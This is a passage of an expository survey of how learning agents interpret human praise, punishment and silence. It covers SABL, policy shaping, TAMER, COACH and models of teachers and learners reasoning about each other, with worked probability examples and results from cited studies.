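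| 10% / 10% (balanced) | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 90% / 10% (punishment-focused) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Praise and punishment give the same evidence about whether an action was right, however often the trainer stays silent. The factor $1-\mu_+$ or $1-\mu_-$ appears in the probability of the feedback after both a right and a wrong action, so it cancels when the two are compared. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. The silence rates $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ affect only the evidence from silence, which is uninformative when the two rates are equal.

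A learner with the wrong idea of the trainer's habits can get stuck on a wrong action. Suppose it mistakes a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one. It tries a wrong action, gets no feedback and raises its belief that the action is correct to 0.67. SABL always takes the action with the highest belief, so it repeats this one, again gets no feedback and raises the belief to 0.93. An occasional punishment lowers the belief, but this trainer punishes less than a tenth of wrong actions, and the silences in between raise it by more than the punishments lower it.

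The model leaves out the strength of a signal, so "good" and "great!" count the same. Loftin and colleagues point out that a strong signal may reflect the trainer's frustration or her opinion of the whole session as easily as the merit of the action. SABL also counts only the last signal a trainer gives for an action, so she can correct a mistaken signal.

### Inferring the trainer's habits

In practice the learner doesn't know $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, so Inferring-SABL (I-SABL) infers them from the trainer's past behaviour. If praise and punishment have already shown it the right action in some situations, it can use how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations.

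The learner needs to know the teacher's habits to infer the target policy, but it also needs the policy to infer the habits. I-SABL handles this with expectation maximization, a general method for estimating one quantity when the data also depend on another that is hidden. It starts with a random guess at the target policy and weighs every possible pair of silence rates by how well that pair would explain the whole history if the guess were true. It uses those weights to make a better guess at the policy, and repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. After each new signal it starts over.

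The mathematics of the second step reduces to a tally. For a situation $s$, let $n^+_a$, $n^-_a$ and $n^0_a$ be the number of times that action $a$ has met with praise, punishment and silence. The new guess is the action with the highest score:

$$\alpha\,(n^+_a - n^-_a) + \beta\, n^0_a$$

Dividing both weights by a factor they share leaves $\alpha = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.94 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The other weight, $\beta$, is the average over all pairs of silence rates, weighted as above, of

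$$\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-}{\varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-}$$

Before any feedback, the pairs of rates that make silence evidence that an action was correct exactly balance those that make it evidence that the action was wrong, so $\beta$ is 0. If the learner became certain that the rates were 10% and 90%, $\beta$ would be −1.82, and each silence would count as about 0.6 of a punishment.

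A learner can infer much about a trainer's habits from very little evidence. Suppose it considers only the three sets of habits in the table above, all equally likely, and is already sure of the right action in one situation. It takes that action once and gets praise, then takes a wrong one and gets silence. Its belief that the trainer is reward-focused rises from 0.33 to 0.88. In a new situation, silence after an action would now lower its belief that the action is right from 0.25 to 0.06, almost as far as if it had known the trainer's habits from the start.

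Loftin and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers in a 15 by 15 grid, where the learner had to identify the target policy among 192 candidates. With a reward-focused trainer, SABL needed 65 steps on average when it was given the trainer's feedback habits, and I-SABL, which had to infer them, needed 69. SABL needed 153 steps when it wrongly assumed a balanced trainer, and it failed in most runs when it assumed a punishment-focused one. When the trainer was punishment-focused and SABL was given that information, it needed only 11 punishments or praises. The trainer gave less feedback as the learner improved, and SABL treated each silence as evidence that it was acting correctly.

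### What people did with the silence

To find out whether real trainers have such habits, Loftin and colleagues put a cartoon dog in the middle of a screen. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Volunteers had to teach it to run toward the rat, using one key for reward and another for punishment. They decided for themselves when to stop. The dog's moves did not affect where the next rat appeared, so the task required no planning and positive reward cycles could not arise.

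In two studies, 105 people completed 227 training sessions. Loftin and colleagues classed a session by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback after more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They counted 125 reward-focused sessions, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, with feedback rare in both cases. (The 2014 paper gives the same four numbers as counts of participants, which can't be right for 105 people.)

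The large share of reward-focused sessions is partly due to who took part. Loftin and colleagues had recruited partly from a Facebook group on positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum, and in the first study people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. They later paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Of the 519 sessions in which the learner got at least half the task right at some point, 446 were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. The learner's appearance made no significant difference. A learner can therefore probably infer a good deal from a dog trainer's silence and much less from that of the general public, though a trainer classed as balanced may still lean one way.

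The first study also compared SABL with two learners that counted reward as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numeric learners, and it needed fewer actions to do so.

That result supports the communicative reading less directly than it seems to. SABL can't have won by interpreting silence, because this version assumed equal silence rates and so ignored silence. It may have gained from counting only the last key press, while the numeric learners added up repeated presses and so magnified slips. Averaging feedback causes a separate problem. If the trainer punishes the right move by mistake and then punishes each wrong move once, all four moves average −1. Punishing a wrong move again leaves its average at −1, so the learner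 becomes no less likely to choose it, whereas SABL treats every punishment as further evidence against the move.

The second study, which recruited only dog trainers, is a better test of learning from silence. In about three quarters of its sessions, the trainer began with a reward-focused strategy. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of its sessions, while SABL, which ignores silence, did so in 23%. The two took about equally long to get three quarters of the task right, as one would expect if I-SABL first had to learn the trainer's habits from explicit feedback. Loftin and colleagues did not compare I-SABL with the numeric learners.

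Trainers made errors often enough that a model needs to account for them. Among the volunteers, 8.5% of explicit signals were wrong, as were 3.4% in one group of paid workers. Some trainers also changed their habits partway through, whereas SABL and I-SABL assume that habits stay fixed. In 10 of the 144 sessions in the first study, a trainer began reward-focused and ended balanced. One volunteer described rewarding right moves only at random once the dog was doing well, so silence no longer indicated a wrong move.

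### Policy shaping, TAMER and COACH

SABL was one of several methods from those years that no longer treated feedback as an ordinary reward. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* classified them by how each interprets a feedback signal.

Policy shaping takes it as a label on the action, "right" or "wrong". In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assumed that each label is correct with probability $C$ and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then

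$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ at 0.7, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give an action a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, of being right. This formula scores each action separately, so several can be right at once. If exactly one of four actions is right, and the other three have no labels, the same evidence gives only 0.64, because the action's prior probability is 0.25 instead of 0.5. This second version gives the same belief as SABL with equal silence rates and $\varepsilon = 1 - C$. Unlike policy shaping, SABL can also use silence as evidence.

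Griffith and colleagues' learner also earned points from the game. For each action, it multiplied the probability based on its own experience by the probability based on the labels, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. In simplified versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, it usually did better than methods that converted labels into rewards, though all the labels came from simulated teachers.

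In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who watched recorded games and marked moves as correct or bad. A program then played 1,000 games using those marks. On one board it averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. The simulated teacher had only one winning policy and marked down every other way of winning, whereas people approved of several. A learner that assumes one right action per state will draw the wrong conclusion from praise when many policies are good enough.

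The people in this experiment stayed silent 30% of the time. Treating their silence as approval improved the program's scores, and it was still the better choice when Cederborg and colleagues had told the teachers that silence would count against a move. This may not show that people intend silence as approval, because the recorded moves were much better than random ones, and marking all of them "good", with no teacher involved, also worked better than marking all of them "bad". Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the moves explains part of the result.

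In an older method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2009) treated each signal as a sample of the trainer's reaction to an action in a state. The learner described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* fits a model that predicts this reaction and takes the action with the highest prediction. It therefore maximises predicted approval, but only one step ahead. This gets it through the corridor where pacing accumulates approval, since at the middle position it predicts 1 for the door and 0 for turning back. Looking only one step ahead makes sense if the trainer's reaction already accounts for an action's long-term effects. TAMER doesn't learn from silence, because a silent trainer may not be paying attention or may have left satisfied.

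COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) takes a signal as a comparison with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model it as the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the learner's current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from the start. Feedback on an action can be modelled as the difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The feedback for the middle action should then be about +0.5 if the learner nearly always takes the worst action, 0 if it takes the best and worst equally often, and about −0.5 if it nearly always takes the best. Feedback for the best action shrinks as the learner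 takes it more often, which would explain why trainers taper off their praise.

Each signal makes the action it refers to more or less likely, in proportion to the signal's size, and silence has no effect. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the trainer's signals equal the advantage, the learner's policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. The trainer would have to see the learner's policy to give such signals exactly, but in practice she estimates it from what the learner does.

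In a test of this idea, Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain tiles. In its first two walks the dog behaved badly, passably or well. On the third it always took the passable route, a safe detour. The workers' feedback on the first step of that third walk depended on how the dog had behaved before. On a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), the median was 24 if the dog had been bad, −23.5 if it had been passable and −18 if it had been good.

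This is a problem for SABL, policy shaping and the action-signaling learner, which all assume that the response depends only on the action and the target. If a dog that has been performing badly is praised for a detour, SABL infers that the detour is probably the target. Later punishments can correct the mistake, but it takes one for each time the detour was praised. The learner could still use Bayes' rule if its feedback model let the teacher's response also depend on the learner's recent behaviour. Bahrpeyma accepts the 2017 finding and describes human feedback as better represented by an advantage than by a reward. However, responses within each group varied widely, so no single formula will fit every trainer.

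MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. The comparison was not neutral, because one of the paper's co-authors did the training and used methods that TAMER does not support. But it did expose a weakness in TAMER. After many quick rewards for staying still, one more made the robot drive off. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. If a reward of 1 moves the prediction for staying halfway towards 1, it drops to 2.5, which is below the prediction for driving. Praise never has this effect on COACH or on the Bayesian learners.

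A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds also has to work out which decision a feedback signal was about, since people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. TAMER spreads each signal over the actions in that window. COACH linked each signal to the decision six steps back and let part of the effect reach earlier decisions. SABL had no such mechanism, and some volunteers complained that their timing was off.

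Later work has mostly extended these methods to larger problems. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the table of labels with a neural network that can generalize to unlabelled states, and treated the true quality of each action as a hidden variable. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied policy shaping to crowds of trainers. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that 50 people who rated agents in real time often gave very different ratings to almost identical behaviour at different moments of the same game, and it treats this as inconsistency. Some of this variation may be the dependence on recent behaviour that COACH describes, and a learner that treated it all as random error would lose that information.

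### Reward functions as hypotheses

The learners described so far reason about policies, and a policy specifies an action for every tile. If Fido considers all 2,592 policies equally likely at first, he learns nothing about the other seven tiles from a scolding on one. He can do better by reasoning about what the owner wants, with reward functions as his hypotheses. For each reward function, he uses the Bellman equation to work out which steps would be right, then applies the same feedback model as before. This takes more computation for each hypothesis.

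Suppose Fido knows that the house is worth 1 to his owner and thinks it equally likely that she minds him walking on the flowers (−1 for each garden tile) or that she doesn't. He steps right from the starting tile, into the flowers, and she scolds him. She scolds 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. If she minds about the flowers, the step was wrong. If she doesn't, it was correct, since both routes to the house are four steps long. His belief that she minds therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9. He has also learned something about the three garden tiles he never touched and any other garden he may walk through.

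Loftin and colleagues' grid task had 192 candidate policies, each the best policy for one of 48 possible goals combined with one of four rules about which obstacles to avoid. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL found the right policy in 44 steps on average. The grid has 225 squares, so I-SABL could not have done this by learning each square separately.

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, had a simulated robot on a grid of 50 cells in five colours learn what each colour was worth to the teacher. The robot kept a single best estimate of these values rather than a probability distribution over them. It learned to reach the goal and avoid forbidden cells when simulated teachers compared each action with ideal behaviour, but not when they gave COACH-style feedback, which is relative to the robot's current policy.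 Far-sighted robots then reached the goal but broke many rules, while short-sighted ones kept the rules but rarely reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the feedback and the robot's interpretation of it, since the robot treated each signal as an evaluation of its latest action alone.

Reasoning about rewards also introduces a new kind of error. Different reward functions can favour the same steps, and then the learner can't use feedback on steps to tell which one is right. In Fido's yard, "keep off the flowers" and "stay beside the fence" might lead to the same walk if the fence runs along the path. The difference will show only in another yard, perhaps when the owner isn't there to correct him. If no reward function on the learner's list matches what the teacher wants, more feedback will only make the learner more confident in a wrong one.

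Much recent work on learning rewards uses a shared formula for human input of all kinds, which Jeon and colleagues introduced in 2020 as reward-rational choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$P(c \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r_w(\psi(c))\big)$$

The person picks an option $c$ from those available, $\psi$ translates that option into a course of behaviour, and $r_w$ is how good the behaviour is if the person's priorities are $w$. $\beta$, which is unrelated to the weight in I-SABL, sets how reliably people pick the better option. At 0 they pick at random. For demonstrations, the value $Q$ of each step replaces $r_w$. In Fido's yard, the first step up the path has a value of 0.729 and the step into the flowers about −0.41, so with $\beta$ at 2 Fido would expect his owner's demonstration to start up the path 91% of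 the time. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, between the behaviour so far and whatever the robot would have done next.

Praise and blame fit this scheme less easily. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which compares six kinds of feedback, sets the reward of a whole stretch of behaviour equal to the rating the person gave. The learner therefore uses ratings as evidence about a reward function rather than simply collecting them. But this method doesn't account for a trainer's habits. If she praises less as the learner improves, the later, better behaviour will appear to be worth less.

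The mathematics doesn't require that choice. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward model from several kinds of feedback and gives each kind its own likelihood, which contains everything specific to that kind, just as SABL's likelihood contains its silence rates. The approach also works for feedback in words. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), the learner checks whether each hypothesis is consistent with what the teacher said. If the learner guesses heads and is told "match", it can rule out a coin that never lands heads but not a fair coin. The paper also proves that no learner can use feedback to improve if the feedback is unrelated to reward.

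## Letting teacher and learner reason about each other

A teacher who knows that her learner is L0 can often do better by favouring the signals that lead L0 to the truth than by reporting on each action by a fixed rule. This makes her T1, and a learner that realizes this should read the same signals differently, as L1 does. The teacher can then adapt to L1, and the learner to her, with no obvious place to stop.

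### "Good" or "excellent"

Suppose Fido's owner comments on a step by saying either "good" or "excellent." The step is either the best one available or merely acceptable, and before she speaks Fido thinks these are equally likely. "Good" is true of both kinds of step, but "excellent" is true only of the best.

T0 picks at random among the true words. She calls every acceptable step "good", and she calls half of the best steps "good" and the other half "excellent". If L0 hears "excellent", it is certain that the step was the best. If it hears "good", Bayes' rule gives

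$$P(\text{best} \mid \text{"good"}) = \frac{0.5 \times \frac{1}{2}}{0.5 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

T1 picks each word in proportion to the probability L0 would assign to the truth after hearing it. If the step was the best, that probability is 1 for "excellent" and 1/3 for "good", so she says "excellent" three-quarters of the time and "good" one-quarter. If the step was merely acceptable, "good" is still her only true word. L1 applies Bayes' rule to this teacher, so after "good" its belief in "best" is (1/4)/(1 + 1/4), or 1/5. In the next round, T2 calls a best step "good" one time in six, and L2's belief in "best" after "good" falls to 1/7.

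| Round | How often the teacher calls a best step "good" | Learner's belief in "best" after "good" | Chance that the learner guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1/22 | 1/23 | 0.96 |

The last column assumes that the learner draws its guess from its belief, so when L0 hears "good", it guesses "acceptable" two times in three. The dictionary meaning of "good" stays the same throughout the table, but in practice the word comes to mean "good and no better", because the teacher would probably have said so if the step had been excellent.

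### A fixed point or a few rounds

Shafto and colleagues stated the general form of this reasoning in their model of teaching by example, known as rational pedagogy. Write $h$ for what the teacher wants to convey and $d$ for the signal she sends:

$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the teacher's sharpness. When $\alpha = 0$, she picks at random among the true signals, as T0 does. When $\alpha = 1$, she picks in proportion to the learner's belief, as in the table. As $\alpha$ grows, she gets closer to always sending the most helpful signal. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout.

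Shafto and colleagues look for a fixed point, a teacher and a learner who satisfy both equations at once. In the example, this is an owner who always calls the best step "excellent" and the acceptable one "good", and a Fido who expects that. One way to find it is to repeat the steps above until the numbers stop changing. They stress that their theory describes the end of that process, and that a mind might get there without explicit recursion.

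Their worked example is a simpler version of the rectangle game they later gave to people. The teacher has in mind an unbroken stretch of cells in a three-cell strip, and she labels two of the cells as inside or outside it. If the stretch is the whole strip, she can choose from three true pairs of labels. Labelling the two end cells "inside" leaves the learner only one possibility, while either of the other pairs leaves two. A random teacher would use each pair a third of the time. After one round of reasoning, she labels the ends half the time and uses each of the other pairs a quarter of the time.

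The equations usually have more than one solution. If either word could describe either kind of step, an owner who called the best steps "good" and the acceptable ones "excellent" would be just as successful with a dog that knew her habit. The solution that teacher and learner reach depends on where they start, so the model needs an initial teacher. Shafto and colleagues consider one that picks an example at random and then labels it correctly ("weak sampling") and one that picks at random from the examples that are true of the target ("strong sampling"). T0 in the table uses strong sampling.

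The other main model comes from the study of language. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, asked how a listener knows which object a speaker means. Suppose a speaker may use only one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If she says "blue", a literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so she would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits only that object, so she would say "blue" half the time. A listener who takes this into account gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

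This became the rational speech act model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener who inverts the speaker. The speaker's rule is

$$P_S(d \mid h) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_L(h \mid d) - C(d)]\big)$$

where $C(d)$ is the cost of producing the signal. With no costs, this is the same rule that Shafto and colleagues use. The practical differences are that speech act models usually stop after a round or two, treat $\alpha$ as a number to fit to data, and begin with a literal listener.

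Starting with a literal listener changes the figures slightly. Hearing "good" rules nothing out for this listener, whose belief stays at 1/2. The beliefs that follow are 1/4 and 1/6, where the table has 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. Weak sampling would also give 1/2. If the owner chose a word first and then reported truthfully whether it applied, "good" would apply every time she chose it, so Fido would learn nothing from hearing that it did.

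Sharpness makes a much bigger difference. With $\alpha$ at 2, T1 weights the words by the squares of L0's beliefs, 1/9 and 1, so she calls a best step "good" only one time in ten, and L1's belief falls to 1/11. With $\alpha$ at 1, the belief would not fall that far until L4. If she always picks the most helpful word, L1 is right every time after one round.

Extreme sharpness is risky, however. Choosing only the best signal is ideal if the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks, but she usually doesn't, so Shafto and colleagues preferred a softer rule. The learner has a similar problem. At sharpness 2, L2 gives "best" a probability of 1/123 after "good", so an owner who absent-mindedly calls an excellent step "good" will convince it of something false.

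Some evidence supports stopping early. Frank and Goodman asked one group of people to bet on which word a speaker would use and another to bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group bet on the object after being told that the speaker had used an unknown word. These bets measured how much each object stood out on its own, and the model used them as the listener's prior. With one round of reasoning and $\alpha$ at 1, the model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Excluding predictions of 0% and 100% lowered the listener correlation to 0.87. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) caps its listener at a depth of two, citing evidence that people in strategic games rarely go further. However, these findings don't establish how deeply a learner should reason if it is able to go further.

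### When every target gets through

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, found that the recursion was an old piece of matrix arithmetic. Write a 1 wherever a word is true of a kind of step and a 0 wherever it is false:

| | Acceptable | Best |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1 | 1 |
| "Excellent" | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its total gives T0, in which the teacher's probabilities for each kind of step add up to 1. Dividing each row of T0 by its total gives L0. Because the two kinds of step are equally likely to begin with, this division is all that Bayes' rule requires. Dividing each column of L0 by its total gives T1, and so on. Mathematicians call this alternation Sinkhorn scaling, which is also used to model transport and rank web pages.

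Sinkhorn and Knopp proved in 1967 that the process converges for a square table if the table has at least one positive diagonal. A positive diagonal pairs each target with a different signal that is literally possible for it. The table here has just one, which pairs "good" with acceptable steps and "excellent" with the best steps. At the limit, the teacher's and learner's tables are identical, and every row and column adds up to 1.

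The example illustrates the proof that Yang and colleagues sketch, which tracks the product of the two diagonal entries. This product is 1 × 1/2 for T0 and 2/3 × 1 for L0, followed by 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Each step divides the product by the row or column totals. Those totals average 1, and positive numbers that average 1 never multiply to more than 1, so the division can't make the product smaller. The product also can't exceed 1, so it must settle, and it settles only when all the totals are 1.

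To measure how well the pair communicate at the limit, Yang and colleagues define the cooperative index. With $n$ targets, it is

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,T_{ij}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the teacher sends signal $i$ for target $j$ and $L_{ij}$ is the learner's belief in target $j$ after signal $i$. It is the same chance of a right guess as in the last column of the first table, carried on to the limit. They proved that it equals 1 if and only if the table has exactly one positive diagonal. The reason is that an entry on some positive diagonal never shrinks to zero, while every other entry does. With exactly one such diagonal, each target ends up with a single signal that means nothing else.

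A scale of praise always passes this test if it has as many words as there are levels of merit and each word is true from a different level upward. The top word fits only the top level, which leaves only one place for the next word down, and so on. If "good" and "excellent" were synonyms, all four entries would be 1 and there would be two positive diagonals. Each entry would settle at 1/2, and Fido would do no better than chance, because mutual reasoning cannot separate words that start out with the same meaning.

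Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extended the convergence proof to tables with different numbers of signals and targets. They also proved that a small enough change in the starting table makes only a small change at the limit. But a change of 0.01 can still matter. Suppose the 0 in the table becomes 0.01, because T0 occasionally calls an acceptable step "excellent". The table then has two positive diagonals, with products of 1 and 0.01. Wang and colleagues show that the scaling never alters the ratio of such products, so at the limit the larger entries must be ten times the smaller ones, 10/11 against 1/11. The cooperative index is then 0.83, so an error in about one acceptable step out of a hundred reduces accuracy by a sixth.

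So the perfect result depends on the learner treating some signals as impossible for some targets. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a curve-fitting example, where only a noise model that ruled out large errors could reach perfect transmission at every signal strength. The volunteers who trained the cartoon dog did give some wrong signals, and a learner that treated such errors as impossible would soon rule out the correct target.

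### Why the example converges slowly

In the original table, the learner's remaining doubt after "good" is 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. Because the denominator grows by only 2 each round, the doubt doesn't fall below 1/100 until L49, or below 1/1000 until L499.

Sinkhorn scaling is often much faster. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that it amounts to looking for a multiplier for each row and each column that together produce the required totals. *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution* (2022) distinguishes two cases. If such multipliers exist, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. If the table can only approach the required totals, the process still converges, but the error doesn't keep shrinking by any constant factor.

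The example is the second case. The 1 where "good" meets "best" has to become 0, and no positive multiplier turns a 1 into a 0. By the fiftieth round, each further round removes only about 2% of the remaining doubt. In the table with 0.01 in the corner, no entry has to become 0, and the gap to the limit shrinks by about a third every round, though the limit itself is worse. According to *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023), Léger gave a general bound in 2021 that covers every case in which the procedure converges, and that bound also shrinks more slowly than by a constant factor each round.

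Wang and colleagues point out that an entry that lies on no positive diagonal has no effect on the limit, so one can delete such entries first. Deleting the 1 where "good" meets "best" leaves a table that is already at the limit. Fido could skip the recursion by noticing that "excellent" can't be used for an acceptable step, so "good" must be reserved for it. People may well reason more like this than by working through the levels up to L49.

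### Moving probability at the lowest cost

The same arithmetic solves a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, of how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, treat teaching as a version of this, called optimal transport. The targets are the original pile, the signals are the new shape, and a plan $P$ says how much of each target's probability goes to each signal. The best plan minimizes

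$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} - \frac{1}{\lambda}H(P)$$

For the teacher, $C_{ij}$ is minus the logarithm of the learner's belief in target $j$ after signal $i$, plus the teacher's cost of using that signal. $H(P)$ is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan spreads probability more evenly. A large $\lambda$ makes the plan sharper because cost then matters more than entropy. The plan must also match a prior over targets and a prior over signals, so the total probability of each target and each signal is fixed.

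That last condition explains why the example ends in perfect communication. With equal priors, half the steps are acceptable, and the owner must say "good" half the time. Acceptable steps can only be called "good", so they account for every use of that word. The best steps must therefore be called "excellent", whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Suppose instead that "good" is a biscuit, "excellent" is a piece of steak, and the owner's prior is to give three biscuits for every steak. When the step was the best, T1 weighs the biscuit at 3 × 1/3 and the steak at 1 × 1. These weights are equal, so she gives each half the time, as T0 did, and the learner's belief after a biscuit stays at 1/3 however long they reason about each other. A cost of about 1.1 for the steak in the speech act formula has the same effect when $\alpha$ is 1. In this example, then, the benefit of mutual reasoning depends on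 the more informative signal being about as easy to give as the vaguer one.

The transport view also puts the various models on one scale. As Wang and colleagues classify them, rational pedagogy and cooperative inference run the scaling until it converges, speech act models stop after one or two steps, and machine teaching, which looks for the best training examples for an algorithm, takes one step and then picks the single best signal. They argue that the early stoppers are often far from the best plan and suffer more when each party misjudges the other. (The two may also reason to different depths, a case that *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) takes up.)

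The correspondence is looser when the sharpness $\lambda$ differs from 1, and the two models agree after one round but then diverge. The transport version raises L0's beliefs to the power $\lambda$ once and then scales as usual. With $\lambda = 2$, the example gives 1/11, 1/13 and 1/15 in successive rounds. The speech act model squares the beliefs again at every round, which gives 1/11 and then 1/123.

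### When deeper reasoning makes things worse

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that an extra round of recursion does not always make communication more effective. Many researchers had thought it did, and every extra round helped in the first table. When Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018) examined how effectiveness changes with the number of recursions, in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, the evidence came from simulations.

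By utility they mean the logarithm of the listener's belief in the truth, minus the cost of the signal. They showed that the recursion climbs a different quantity:

$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha = H(\text{signal} \mid \text{target}) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{utility}]$$

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's choice of signal once the target is fixed. It is highest when she picks at random, and Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret it as saving effort, because choosing a precise word takes work. Each update by the teacher or the learner raises $\mathcal{G}_\alpha$ or leaves it unchanged. The learner's update affects only the second term, so it can never lower expected utility. The teacher's update affects both terms, so it can lower expected utility if it raises the entropy enough to compensate.

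For example, suppose the initial teacher says "excellent" of 90% of the best steps and 10% of the acceptable ones, and "good" of the rest. The learner then gives odds of 9 to 1 that a step called "excellent" is one of the best, and the same odds that a step called "good" is only acceptable. Because these probabilities are symmetrical, each round raises the odds to the power $\alpha$.

| Sharpness | Odds at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
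|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |

When $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of a right guess falls from 0.82 to 0.63 to 0.54 and approaches 0.5. Expected utility falls from −0.33 to −0.56 to −0.66, while $\mathcal{G}_\alpha$ rises from 0.16 to 0.28 to 0.33. The words eventually lose all meaning, even though both parties follow the rules correctly at every round.

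Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that the critical value of $\alpha$ is 1 when targets are equally likely, signals cost nothing, there are as many signals as targets and no signal is strictly impossible. A teacher who chooses signals at random achieves the highest $\mathcal{G}_\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at or below 1, and a teacher with a separate signal for every target achieves it when $\alpha$ is at or above 1. Sharpness therefore can't simply replace depth, even though one sharp round had the same effect as four ordinary ones in the earlier example, because it also determines whether extra depth moves the teacher toward random signals or separate ones.

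If meanings are strict and the first teacher chooses uniformly among the true words, expected utility can't fall. Her entropy starts at its maximum, so it can't rise, and $\mathcal{G}_\alpha$ can't fall. The original example meets this condition, and even with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the chance of a right guess rises from 0.67 to 0.75. It stops there because the learner's belief in "best" after "good" stays at 1/4. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that earlier simulations missed the problem because they usually began near maximum entropy.

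They also propose a modified model, borrowed from data compression theory, in which the teacher weighs each signal by how often she already uses it. In the original example, T0 says "good" three times as often as "excellent" overall. This is the same 3-to-1 weighting as with the biscuits and the steak, so at a sharpness of 1 nothing ever changes and the chance of a right guess stays at 0.67. At that sharpness, then, whether reasoning about each other helps at all depends on a seemingly technical modelling choice.

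Data from people don't settle which version is right. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both with data from an existing experiment in which one face had only a moustache, a second had glasses and a moustache, and a third had a hat and glasses. On hearing "glasses", a thoughtful listener should choose the second face, because "hat" would have picked out the third. The standard model matched people's choices best after one round with a sharpness of 0.9 (a correlation of 0.98), and the modified one after five rounds with a sharpness of 1.2 (0.97). Both fitted worse with further rounds. The table of which words apply to which faces has exactly one positive diagonal, so the full recursion would reach certainty at a sharpness of 1, and people apparently stop well short of it.

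### From words to biscuits

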